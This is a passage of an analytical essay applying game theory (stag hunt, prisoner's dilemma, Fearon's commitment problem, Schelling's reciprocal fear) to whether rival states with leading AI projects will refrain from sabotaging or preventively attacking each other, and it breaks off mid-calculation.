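# When Powerful AI-Equipped Rivals Leave Each Other Alone: Testing Whether Mutual Non-Interference Is Stable

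## What mutual non-interference means and when it is an equilibrium

Mutual non-interference means that two or more rivals refrain from attacking, sabotaging or coercing each other's core assets, including their AI projects. They may still compete and spy on each other, and they need no formal agreement. Whether the relationship lasts depends largely on whether it is an equilibrium, which in game theory is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Strategists studied this question for decades in connection with nuclear weapons. AI has revived it because some strategists expect that the first state to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks) would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. A state that believes this, and believes its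 rival is ahead, has a reason to wreck the rival's project while it still can.

### The actors and what counts as interference

The actors are mainly states with leading AI projects, at present the United States and China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model only two states because so few places have the computing power and talent that superintelligence would require. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also model two states and assume that governments steer what their companies do. That assumption is shaky, but the logic is easier to see with two players who each make one decision.

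Interference can range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on datacenters. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) mention both in their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Coercion also counts, such as threatening to cut a datacenter's power unless training stops, even if nobody carries out the threat. Building AI faster than a rival is not interference, although it may give the rival a motive to interfere. Refusing to sell chips is not interference either, because it leaves the rival's own assets unchanged. Espionage is harder to classify. Copying a model does not damage it, but an intruder who can copy files can often corrupt them too, and the victim may not be able to tell which the intruder came to do.

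A state may strike first for defensive reasons either preemptively, because it expects to be struck very soon, or preventively, because it expects its rival to be much stronger later. Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt is the usual example of preemption, while its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study of both kinds of attack, also counts the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preventive. Officials and many analysts have confused the two, according to the foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray. The distinction matters because international law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defense but usually does not accept a preventive one.

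Most imaginable attacks on an AI project would be preventive, because rivals would fear what the owner of a training run could do a year or two later rather than any immediate threat. Burdette and Demelash frame the danger this way in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Preemption becomes a motive once sabotage is already a real prospect and each side wonders whether the other will move first.

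### The game

Suppose two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to strike or refrain. Four letters stand for one state's payoffs in the four possible outcomes, and the other state faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival refrains | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | R | S |
| **Strike** | T | P |

R is the value of continued peace, T the value of striking a restrained rival, P the value when both strike, and S the value of being struck while holding back. Each value is the leaders' own overall judgment, including damage, retaliation, reputation, and standing relative to the rival. Relative standing can determine whether non-interference is an equilibrium. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell uses a simple game to connect the feasibility of cooperation with states' concern for relative gains. The payoff numbers below are illustrations,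 not measurements.

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium of the single game only if neither side would gain by striking while its rival refrains. Refraining then brings R and striking brings T, so R must be at least T. If R = 10, restraint is an equilibrium when T = 8 but not when T = 12. P and S don't affect this test, however bad it would be to be struck, because the rival refrains in the proposed equilibrium.

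Mutual attack is an equilibrium if P exceeds S, because a state that expects a strike then does better to strike too. Assuming both sides prefer mutual peace to mutual attack, combining the two comparisons gives four games.

| | P above S | S above P |
|---|---|---|
| **R above T** | Stag hunt: both refrain, or both strike | Harmony: both refrain |
| **T above R** | Prisoner's dilemma: both strike | Chicken: one strikes, the other absorbs it |

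In the prisoner's dilemma, each side strikes regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than under peace. In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather have the stag, provided the others stay at their posts. Harmony can also occur in practice. In October 1973 Israel decided against a preemptive attack on Egypt because, as *Striking First* explains, the political costs outweighed a considerable military advantage. In the terms of the table, those costs pushed P below S.

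Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the present rivalry. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China with sabotage as an explicit option and finds that cooperation yields the most economic growth while mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. But Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma, where that result follows from the assumption that T exceeds R, and this assumption needs its own defense. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, points to mutual nuclear deterrence as a counterexample. If each side can retaliate after a first strike, and striking first only weakens the retaliation, the game might be a stag hunt, with payoffs of 0 for mutual restraint, −2 for striking a restrained rival, −4 when both strike and −5 for being struck.

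Abraham and colleagues derive the line between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt for a related choice, whether to accelerate development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Let A be the value of getting AGI first, B the value of coming second, x the chance (below one-half) that a country that holds back still beats one that accelerates, and c the harm that a hasty AGI does to both. A country gains by accelerating against a restrained rival only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With A = 20, B = 4 and x = 0.25, the left side is 4, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 3 and a stag hunt if c is 6. Roussel and colleagues find the same split using more variables. They call the two regions "Preemption", where racing is the only stable outcome, and "Trust", where a mutual pause is also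 stable but each side fears that the other will exploit it. Preemption dominates when the rivals are nearly level.

This suggests that the game two states are in depends on their circumstances. They may be in a stag hunt over each other's datacenters this year and in a prisoner's dilemma next year if a new cyberweapon raises T enough.

### How confident each side has to be

An equilibrium is not a forecast. In a stag hunt mutual restraint and mutual attack are both stable, and a state still has to guess which one it is in. Let q be its confidence that the rival will refrain. Refraining is then worth qR + (1 − q)S on average and striking is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Refraining is the better choice when q(R − T) is at least (1 − q)(P − S), which rearranges to

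q ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

R − T is what a state loses by striking a rival that would have left it alone, and P − S is what it gains by striking a rival that was going to strike anyway. With R = 10, T = 8, P = 3 and S = 0, the threshold is 3/(2 + 3) = 0.6. If T rises to 9.5, the threshold becomes 3/(0.5 + 3), or about 0.86. Peace is still an equilibrium and still the outcome both states prefer, but a state that put the probability of the rival's restraint at 80% would attack. The threshold also depends on how much damage a state suffers if it holds back and is struck. If T is 8 but hardened datacenters and off-site copies of models raise S from 0 to 2, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 1/3, the same as for the deterrence payoffs above.

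Each state must also consider the other's threshold. If one side needs 0.6 and the other needs 0.86, the first has to judge both whether its rival is peaceful and whether the rival is 86 percent sure that the first side will leave it alone. Doubts of this kind can lead two states that both want peace into war. This connects the game to the security dilemma that Robert Jervis analyzed, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe.

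Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, show how much confidence a state can reasonably have in its rival's restraint when neither side knows exactly how much the other values peace. They call T − R the predatory motive for conflict and P − S the preemptive one. In their model, each side gets a private and slightly inaccurate reading of the value of peace, and attacks if the reading falls below some cutoff. If a state's reading is exactly at the cutoff, its rival's reading is about as likely to be lower as higher, so the state's confidence in the rival's restraint can be only one-half. Peace between equal rivals therefore survives only if the confidence threshold is below one-half, meaning that R − T exceeds P − S. This holds even when the readings are almost perfectly accurate.

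The first example fails this stricter test, since 2 is less than 3. Peace would pass only if T fell below 7. One-half is a sensible default for rivals that have no hotlines, inspections or other ways to learn each other's intentions, but it may not hold for rivals that do, because the model leaves these out.

### Repeated play and its limit

Now let T be 12, so that striking pays in the single game. Rivals that meet again and again can still hold back, because today's attack has a price tomorrow. Suppose each follows a simple rule, known as a grim trigger: refrain as long as the other has refrained, and after any strike, strike in every later period. Let d be the discount factor, the weight a state gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. Permanent peace is worth R/(1 − d). Striking brings T once and P in every period afterwards, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Peace is worth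 at least as much when

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

and with these numbers that is 2/9, or about 0.22. Even a government that cared only a quarter as much about next year as about this one would hold back.

The bar is low because the rule assumes that the victim notices the attack and knows who did it, and that neither side knows which round is the last. If they did know, both would strike in the last round because no punishment could follow. Expecting that, both would also strike in the round before, and so on back to the start. Abraham and colleagues add a difficulty specific to AI, which is that AGI's arrival ends the game they model. Cooperation is easier to sustain in their model when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the ordinary returns of each round then count for more. Threats of later punishment should therefore weaken as both sides come to think a breakthrough is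 close.

The victim must also survive in a condition to punish. Let e be the chance that the attacker wins so completely that nobody can punish it, and suppose that it then goes on collecting T in every period. With probability 1 − e the attack falls short and both sides drop to P as before. The condition for restraint becomes

d(1 − e) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint fails once e passes about 0.75. This assumes that total victory is worth no more per period than one successful raid, but a decisive strategic advantage would presumably be worth much more. If it brings 30 per period instead of 12, peace is worth 100 in total and striking is worth 39 + 243e, so restraint fails once e passes about 0.25.

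A prize of this kind can also make patient governments more likely to attack. Suppose T = 8 again, so that striking is worse than refraining in the first period, with a 0.3 chance of a permanent win worth 30 per period and P = 3 otherwise. A government that considers only the present compares 8 with 10 and refrains. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 gives most weight to the later periods, which are worth 11.1 each on average after a strike, and attacks. Attacking becomes the better choice above a discount factor of about 0.65. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, find the same effect in a fuller model, where winning today makes winning tomorrow easier and war becomes more likely the more the future matters. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a related prediction in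 a laboratory, and their subjects fought more often as the future became more important. The experiment is decent evidence that people respond to this incentive when the rules spell it out, but it did not test whether a cabinet would believe in a permanent victory over a nuclear power.

A cabinet has good reasons to doubt that an attack would work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's AI program, and that striking its datacenters would mean attacking a state with nuclear weapons. They also report that some analysts fear superintelligence could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defense leak-proof, while James Fearon argues that countermeasures could still defeat such efforts. So e is probably small for an attack launched today, and the serious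 disagreement is about how large it would be after one side has pulled far ahead.

Judging whether non-interference is stable in a real rivalry therefore requires estimating four things. The first is the gain from striking, which includes T − R, P − S and the chance of a victory that nobody can punish. The second is the speed of growth, because a state that expects to fall behind values continued peace less, as in Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war. The third is what each side can see, which limits how confident it can be in the other's restraint and affects whether punishment would reach the right culprit. The fourth is what each side can promise, and whether it would still want to keep the promise once it became the stronger.

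## Checking whether fear of a first strike could start a conflict

The incentive to strike out of fear depends on P − S, the gain from striking instead of waiting to be struck. Testing for this danger requires finding out the size of P − S for each side, how likely each side thinks an attack is, and whether one side's worry increases the other's.

### Schelling's reciprocal fear

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either thought gives him a reason to fire first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He asked whether a small temptation to strike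 first could grow into a war between rational opponents as each side tried to guess what the other was thinking.

His first answer was no. He gave mutual peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each side also had some chance, known to both, of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by accident. A state should hold back as long as its rival's chance of attacking is below 1 − v, where v is the value of a successful surprise attack. Here that limit is one-half. This rule is the confidence threshold in another form. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking wrongly, both still choose peace. If state A's chance is 80 percent, state B attacks in self-defense, and A foresees this and attacks too. Worrying about the other side's worry adds nothing, because both sides know these chances and can work out whether they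 are high enough to justify attacking.

Fear grows when people react instead of calculating. A nervous householder is more likely to fire, which makes the burglar nervous too and raises the danger for both. Schelling found the same pattern among calm governments that rely on imperfect warning systems. A system that almost never misses a real attack will sometimes mistake a seagull for a bomber. When danger seems to rise, a government accepts more false alarms to avoid being surprised. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival accepts more false alarms too.

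A simple version shows how far this can go. Let a be the chance that a state attacks by mistake when it sees no danger from its rival, and let m be the amount its chance rises for each point of increase in the rival's. If the two sides are alike, the chance settles at

a / (1 − m).

With a at 1 percent and m at 0.5, each side ends up with a 2 percent chance of attacking by mistake. With m at 0.9 the figure is 10 percent, and if m reaches 1 it never settles. (All these numbers are illustrations.)

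Both governments would be safer if their systems were slower to react to a suspected attack, but neither can easily tell how long the other would wait to confirm one. Schelling also showed that a state can gain by reducing its own ability to surprise its rival, or even by paying for the rival's warning system. He compared the two to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

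### Jervis's four cases

The pressure to strike depends partly on the weapons. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, sorted the possibilities by the offense-defense balance, meaning how much it costs to attack compared with defending, and by whether outsiders can tell if a state is preparing to attack or to defend itself.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
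|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but both sides can often be secure enough |
| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Doubly stable |

In the doubly dangerous case, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have the same reason to use them early. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this case, because leaders believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilization. The navies felt no such pressure because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected a fleet in harbor, so each navy prepared to defend itself. The leaders were wrong about the land war, where trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if they had understood the technology, they would have been in the doubly stable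 case.

So an analyst has to ask what leaders believe as well as what the weapons can do. Leaders can also fail to see that their weapons are vulnerable. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if the superpowers had realized how vulnerable their bombers and missiles were.

Jervis also distinguished two meanings of offensive advantage. Offensive weapons may be cheap to buy, which encourages arms races. Or a state may do better by striking first with the forces it already has than by waiting to be attacked, which encourages preemption. A state could find cyberweapons cheap to build and still have no reason to use them first if its own systems would survive an attack.

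Sarah Kreps applies Jervis's argument to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. She points out that AI progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders find harder to assess than missiles. That puts AI rivals among Jervis's cases where offensive and defensive postures look alike, though whether AI also favors attack is disputed. Kreps concludes that a faster race could be safer because it would shorten the period of uncertainty. But she assumes that governments can observe each other's progress moderately well. If they can't, a faster race mostly gives them less time to assess their rivals.

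### How a few hostile rivals can unravel peace

Schelling's calculating opponents were safe because each knew the other's numbers. A real government has to consider a range of possible rivals. Suppose it thinks 10 percent of them would always attack. The other 90 percent prefer peace but differ in how confident they need to be that the other side won't attack, with thresholds spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

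If only the hostile governments attack, the chance of peace is 0.9. A government that needs a chance of at least 0.95 will therefore attack too. Only governments with thresholds up to 0.9 still hold back. They make up four-fifths of the willing governments, so the chance of peace falls to 0.72. At that level, 44 percent of the willing governments hold back, and the chance falls to 0.40. No government has a threshold that low, so the chance drops to zero. Both cabinets could reason through this whole sequence before either had moved any forces.

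In general, let h be the share of hostile governments and F(q) the share of the others that would settle for confidence q. Each round of reasoning replaces q with

(1 − h) × F(q),

and the process stops when q no longer changes. If the thresholds were spread between 0 and 0.8 instead, every willing government would accept a chance of 0.9, and it would stay there.

In the first population, peace breaks down even if only one government in a thousand is hostile, though this takes nine rounds instead of three. The second remains peaceful until hostile governments make up more than 20 percent. Lowering the thresholds, for example by protecting datacenters so that being struck first does less damage, can therefore do more to prevent conflict than proving that hostile governments are rare.

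Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved a version of this for arming. In their model each government privately knows its cost c of building new weapons. It loses d if it stays unarmed while its rival arms, and gains a small amount μ if it alone arms. A government whose cost is below μ always arms. The others also arm, whatever their costs, if

d × F(c) ≥ c for every possible cost c,

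where F(c) is now the share of governments with costs below c. This means that a government which expects every government with lower costs to arm would rather arm too. If d is 10 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8, a government with a cost of 4 expects half its possible rivals to arm. Its expected loss from staying unarmed is 5, so it arms. If only 5 percent of governments had costs below 4, the expected loss would be 0.5 and it would hold back. When the condition holds, everyone arms in the only equilibrium, however small μ is.

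Talk can reduce this danger even though nobody can enforce a promise. Baliga and Sjöström let each side send a friendly or a hostile message before it decides whether to arm. The most peaceful and the most aggressive governments both send the friendly message, because both want the rival to stay unarmed. Governments in between send the hostile one. They care most about matching the rival's choice, and sending the hostile message lets them predict it, because both sides arm if the rival's message is friendly and neither arms if it is hostile. When both messages are friendly, the peaceful governments hold back. They can do so because the in-between governments, which would otherwise arm out of fear of the aggressive few and so frighten the peaceful ones, have sent the hostile message. A peaceful government will sometimes trust an aggressor, but if aggressors are rare enough, the chance of an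 arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

Baliga and Sjöström say that their model can also describe decisions to go to war, but that talk does not help in two cases. One is when the advantage of striking first is large, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The other is when the trouble comes from faulty warning systems, because a sincere government can still misread a radar screen.

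Hostility does not always spread. According to *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), hostile moves reinforce each other when the losses from conflict are small and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise, a state that expects its rival to be aggressive becomes less inclined to fight, as in the game of chicken. The calculation of how fear spreads applies only to rivals in the first case.

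### Why more weapons can make peace less secure

One would expect more destructive weapons to make attack less attractive. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that this always holds when both sides know exactly how much peace is worth to the other, because P and S then play no part. When each side has slightly different information, their stricter test for equal rivals applies, which can be written as

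R > T + P − S.

Weapons that lower T, the value of striking first, can still do harm if they lower S, the value of being struck first, by more. The numbers below are illustrative, with R set to 10.

| Weapons on both sides | T | P | S | T + P − S | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Middling | 7 | 3 | −2 | 12 | 0.63 |
| Devastating | −10 | −12 | −13 | −9 | 0.05 |

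Moving from light to moderately destructive weapons makes war worse for everybody and an unprovoked attack less tempting, yet peace breaks down because it becomes so dangerous to wait while the other side might strike first. With devastating weapons, it hardly matters who strikes first, so neither side has much reason to attack early. Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this to reconcile the Cold War, in which nuclear weapons probably prevented direct fighting, with African civil wars that the spread of semi-automatic weapons is thought to have fueled.

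An AI-made cyberweapon that could silently disable a rival's command networks or datacenters would probably belong in the middle row, because it would badly hurt a passive victim while leaving the attacker largely unharmed. If both sides acquired such a weapon, it would not produce the stability that nuclear weapons did unless the victim could still retaliate some other way.

Equal strength does not guarantee peace either. Chassang and Padro i Miquel also find that unequal strength can help keep the peace when the two states have different information, because the stronger state has little to fear from waiting and the weaker one gains little by striking first. The weaker state still needs enough weapons to make attacking it not worthwhile.

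### The historical record and machine speed

Fear of a first strike seems to have rarely caused wars. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three preemptive wars since 1816: World War I, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack in 1967. He attributed much of this rarity to politics, because a government that attacks first looks like the aggressor and may lose support abroad. Leaders have often cared more about that than about the military advantage, as Israel's did when they decided not to strike first in 1973.

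*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classes about 29 percent of the 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon as either pre-emptive or preventive, and finds that share rising from 15–18 percent before 1900 to 30–39 percent after 1945. These figures look less reassuring, but they combine the two kinds of war, and if Reiter is right, nearly all of the wars in that 29 percent were preventive.

Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* gives a further reason for the rarity: the advantage of striking first seldom exceeds the costs of war. Let p be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and r its chance if B does. Some peaceful division of whatever they are disputing is better for both sides than attacking as long as

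p − r < the two sides' combined costs of war,

with costs measured as shares of what is at stake. If p is 0.6, r is 0.4 and war costs each side 0.15, the advantage is 0.2 and the costs are 0.3, so a deal exists. If new weapons move the chances to 0.7 and 0.3, the advantage becomes 0.4 and no deal is good enough to stop both sides from attacking.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI weakens the usual reasons for expecting peace. His main example is a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. In such a war, automated systems on two sides react to each other so fast that they do great harm before people understand what is happening. Hotlines and diplomats may be too slow to stop it. He also warns of preemptive war, but mostly means preventive attacks on a rival that is about to gain some overwhelming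 capability.

A flash war resembles Schelling's false-alarm spiral without the pauses for human decisions. Removing those pauses weakens Reiter's political explanation, which requires a leader to think about the costs before attacking. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that developers would have to train an AI warning system largely on simulated attacks, and that an officer who trusted it too much might not overrule a false alarm as Petrov did.

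Suppose a warning system produces 20 false alarms a year. If human checks catch 99.9 percent of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 2 percent a year. If officers trust the system too much and catch only 95 percent, the chance rises to about 64 percent. With the same officers, a better system that produced two false alarms a year would lower it to about 10 percent. AI could make warning safer or more dangerous, depending on whether accuracy improves faster than human checking declines.

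Governments can also decide how much to automate. Horowitz reports that the United States, China, Britain and France have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions about using nuclear weapons. He expects a state to take fewer risks with automation when it is confident of a secure second strike, the ability to absorb any first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. If so, the danger would be greatest between states that already doubt their forces would survive a first strike.

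The nuclear pledges don't cover cyber operations, where automatic responses are easier to justify because an intrusion can spread in seconds. Reiter's record is also a weaker guide here because it counts wars but not covert sabotage, and a state that expects to remain anonymous has less reason to fear looking like the aggressor. His evidence still gives good reason to doubt that two governments with time to think would start a major war out of fear alone, but it is much less useful for predicting how two automated systems would behave when exchanging cyberattacks.

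### Signs that the test is failing

The warning signs are changes that make waiting riskier or leave less time to check. Any one of them can have an innocent explanation, so it is more worrying when several appear together on both sides.

- **Forces that a state must use early or lose.** These include missiles that one strike could destroy, and hidden access to a rival's network that a software update could remove. In a crisis, access of this kind gives its owner a deadline.
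- **Critical assets in one place.** If the only copy of an important model, or the only route for a retaliation order, sits in a single facility, S is very low and the owner will need a great deal of confidence to hold back.
- **Preparations that the rival has to match within hours.** The mobilization races of 1914 had this effect. Suspending outside connections and moving computing work to military sites could look similar to a rival that is already worried.
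- **Looser rules for responding.** A government may require fewer independent confirmations of an attack, let junior officers authorize a counterattack, or allow software to launch one. Rivals often cannot see these changes, and may assume the worst.
- **Leaders who call conflict inevitable.** Bismarck, whom Jervis quotes, said that no government which believed this would let its enemy choose the moment. A leader who has reached that view has already given up most of the confidence that restraint requires, even if nothing about the weapons has changed.

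## Checking whether a rival's growth makes attack worth its cost

A state can have a reason to attack even when it is sure that its rival has no plan to strike. If the rival is growing stronger, fighting now at good odds may look better than living with whatever terms the rival can impose later. This motive has a longer history than the fear of an imminent strike. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive one.

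Decline alone does not explain a war, though. Fighting harms both sides, and a rising state has good reason to avoid an attack while it is still weak. It could offer the declining state a generous share of whatever they dispute, now and later, and both would be better off than if they fought. Fearon asked what stops them from making that deal.

### Why the rising side cannot buy peace

Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide a disputed stake, such as influence over a region, that is worth 1 in every period, forever. With a discount factor of δ, the stake's present value over all periods is 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9. If they fight, the winner takes the stake for good, and the war does damage worth c to the declining state. The rising state's chance of winning is p1 now and p2 from the next period on.

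For the declining state, fighting now is worth

(1 − p1) / (1 − δ) − c.

If it waits, the rising state will use its new strength to demand as much as the other will give up without a fight. That leaves the declining state with 1 − p2 − (1 − δ)c in each later period. The rising state can sweeten the present, but the most it can hand over today is the whole of today's stake. So waiting is worth at most

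1 + δ(1 − p2 − (1 − δ)c) / (1 − δ).

Comparing the two, the declining state fights when

δp2 − p1 > (1 − δ)²c.

Both sides would like a deal that prevents this war by keeping the rising state's later demands small. The deal fails because both know that once the rising state is stronger, it will have a reason to ask for more and nobody will be able to stop it. This is called a commitment problem.

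The two governments in this story make no mistakes about who is stronger or what the other wants, and neither wants war for its own sake. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept, not an attack. In his example, the 1991 war over Kuwait, nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled most of the Gulf's oil could have driven a much harder bargain.

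Fearon's other example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay modest in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the war, since Berlin seems to have hoped that Russia would back down, but he thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war. The condition probably deserves similar weight in general, as a way to identify rivalries in which a crisis over something else is likely to go badly.

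### Speed matters more than size

As an illustration, suppose δ = 0.9 and the rising state's chance of winning jumps from p1 = 0.5 to 0.9 in a single period. The left side of the condition is then 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, and (1 − δ)² is 0.01. The declining state would then seem to fight unless war cost it 31 periods' worth of the stake, about three times the stake's total value.

That cannot be right, because the expression for the later share, 1 − p2 − (1 − δ)c, falls below zero when p2 is 0.9 and war costs more than 1, and a share cannot be negative. With a floor at zero, waiting is worth 1, which is today's stake and nothing afterwards, while fighting is worth 5 − c. So the declining state attacks unless war would cost it at least 4 periods' worth of the stake, or 40 percent of the stake's whole value. If the rival's rise were really so abrupt, few disputes would stay peaceful.

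If the same rise takes 20 periods, at 2 points each, the left side is 0.9 × 0.52 − 0.5 = −0.032 in the first period and becomes more negative as the rise goes on. The declining state therefore never attacks, even if war costs it nothing. To keep this peace, the rising state has to make concessions during its rise. With a costless war, it would have to give the declining state 68 percent of the stake in the first period, although their odds are even, and 30 percent in the last period before the odds settle. After that the declining state's share drops to 10 percent. A rise in eight equal steps is also peaceful at any cost of war, while a rise in seven is peaceful unless war costs almost nothing.

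Rearranging the condition gives a speed limit, the largest rise in one period that the declining state will tolerate:

((1 − δ)p1 + (1 − δ)²c) / δ.

| Cost of war to the declining state, in periods' worth of the stake | Largest tolerable rise in one period, starting from even odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 points |
| 2 | 7.8 points |
| 3 | 8.9 points |
| 4 or more | Any rise |

With these numbers, a sudden rise of 15 points is as dangerous as one of 40, because a war cost just below 4 fails to prevent an attack in either case. This odd result comes from Fearon's assumption that the rising state makes all the demands. That lets it exploit the declining state's wish to avoid war so fully that even a modest shift leaves the declining state with almost nothing.

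Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead lets the declining state make the offers and assumes that war destroys a fraction of the stake. With the same odds and discount factor, a 40-point jump leads to war unless fighting would destroy at least about 24 percent of the stake, while a 10-point jump leads to war only if fighting would destroy less than 4 percent. So the size of the jump does matter when the declining state bargains well. The gradual rise is peaceful in both versions.

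Powell states more generally that bargains fail when the rising side's gain from one period to the next in what it could secure by fighting is larger than what the two sides together would save by keeping the peace. In the jump to 0.9, if each side would lose one period's worth by going to war, the gain is 3.2 and the saving is 2. In the slow rise, the gain is slightly below zero because next period's payoff counts for less than this one's. He finds the same mechanism behind preemptive war, since a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts the odds in the rival's favor.

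Powell's article describes a second route to war, in which the odds stay the same but a state must pay every period to keep up with its rival. If keeping up costs 0.15 of the stake per period, the discounted total at δ = 0.9 is 1.5 times the stake, and a government that thinks it can remove the threat at a cost equal to the stake will be tempted to attack. For AI rivals, this is a reason to watch what the race costs as well as who is winning.

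The condition assumes that the rising state makes the most generous offer possible, the entire stake for one period. Real governments offer far less, so the condition can understate the incentive to attack. It can also overstate that incentive, because it treats war as final, whereas most attacks on a weapons program or a datacenter only delay the rival.

### The RAND framework

Burdette and Demelash adapt this logic to AGI with four variables, which Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in full in his newsletter *Import AI 430*. They are the character of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and how far leaders regard conflict with the rival as inevitable. The shift and the costs correspond to Fearon's p1, p2 and c. Fearon has no variable for effectiveness because he assumes that war settles everything. The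 last variable is the most interesting because Fearon takes it for granted that a stronger rival will press its advantage, while Burdette and Demelash treat this as something leaders may or may not believe. They count expecting extortionate demands, as well as expecting war, as expecting conflict.

Their main finding is that the danger increases when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and increases further if leaders also expect the change to come fast and the first mover's lead to last. They judge war unlikely in absolute terms, but consider an attack more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both judgments.

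Although people may picture the laggard as the desperate party, a state that alone has AGI is the declining side in Fearon's terms, because it is at its peak and expects its odds to get worse. It has a great deal to lose when its rival catches up, and its AI may reduce the losses it would suffer by attacking. The laggard would have to strike a state that may already be hard to hurt. Ranking the leader's attack as the greater danger is a reasoned guess, because it rests on two analysts' judgments about three scenarios and no state has yet held such a monopoly.

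### What attacks on nuclear programs show

Nuclear programs come closest to testing the model. A bomb strengthens a weak state almost in one step, which is the pattern the model predicts is dangerous, and the state's enemies usually know about the program beforehand. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. But the prospect of an abrupt power shift is evidently not enough to cause an attack, since the United States did not bomb the Soviet program in the 1940s, or North Korea's in 1994, when the Pentagon drew up plans to do so.

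Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for other factors in a 2010 statistical study of attacks on nuclear programs from 1941 to 2000, including attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. States were more likely to target a nuclear program if they had already fought its owner, if the owner was highly autocratic, or if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. None of these factors appears in Fearon's condition, but they fit it better if we read c as the losses from war measured in periods' worth of the stake. Two states that agree on most things have a small stake between them, so a war that destroys a given number of cities makes c very large. Britain's first nuclear test, in 1952, increased its power, but the United States did not consider bombing it.

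The American government made something close to this calculation about China in 1963 and 1964. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask Nikita Khrushchev about acting together to limit the Chinese program, but Khrushchev was not interested. The following year a State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the military balance in Asia, and that a strike would probably buy only a few years. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb a month later. In the model's terms, they expected the odds to shift slowly, because a first test is a long way from an arsenal that can reach American cities. They were right that the shift would be slow, but this is a single case, and other officials had argued the opposite.

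The State Department's other point, that a strike would only buy time, calls for its own arithmetic. Let g be the share of the stake that the attacker would lose in each period once its rival had risen, and n the number of periods by which an attack delays the rise. The delay is worth

g × δ(1 − δⁿ) / (1 − δ).

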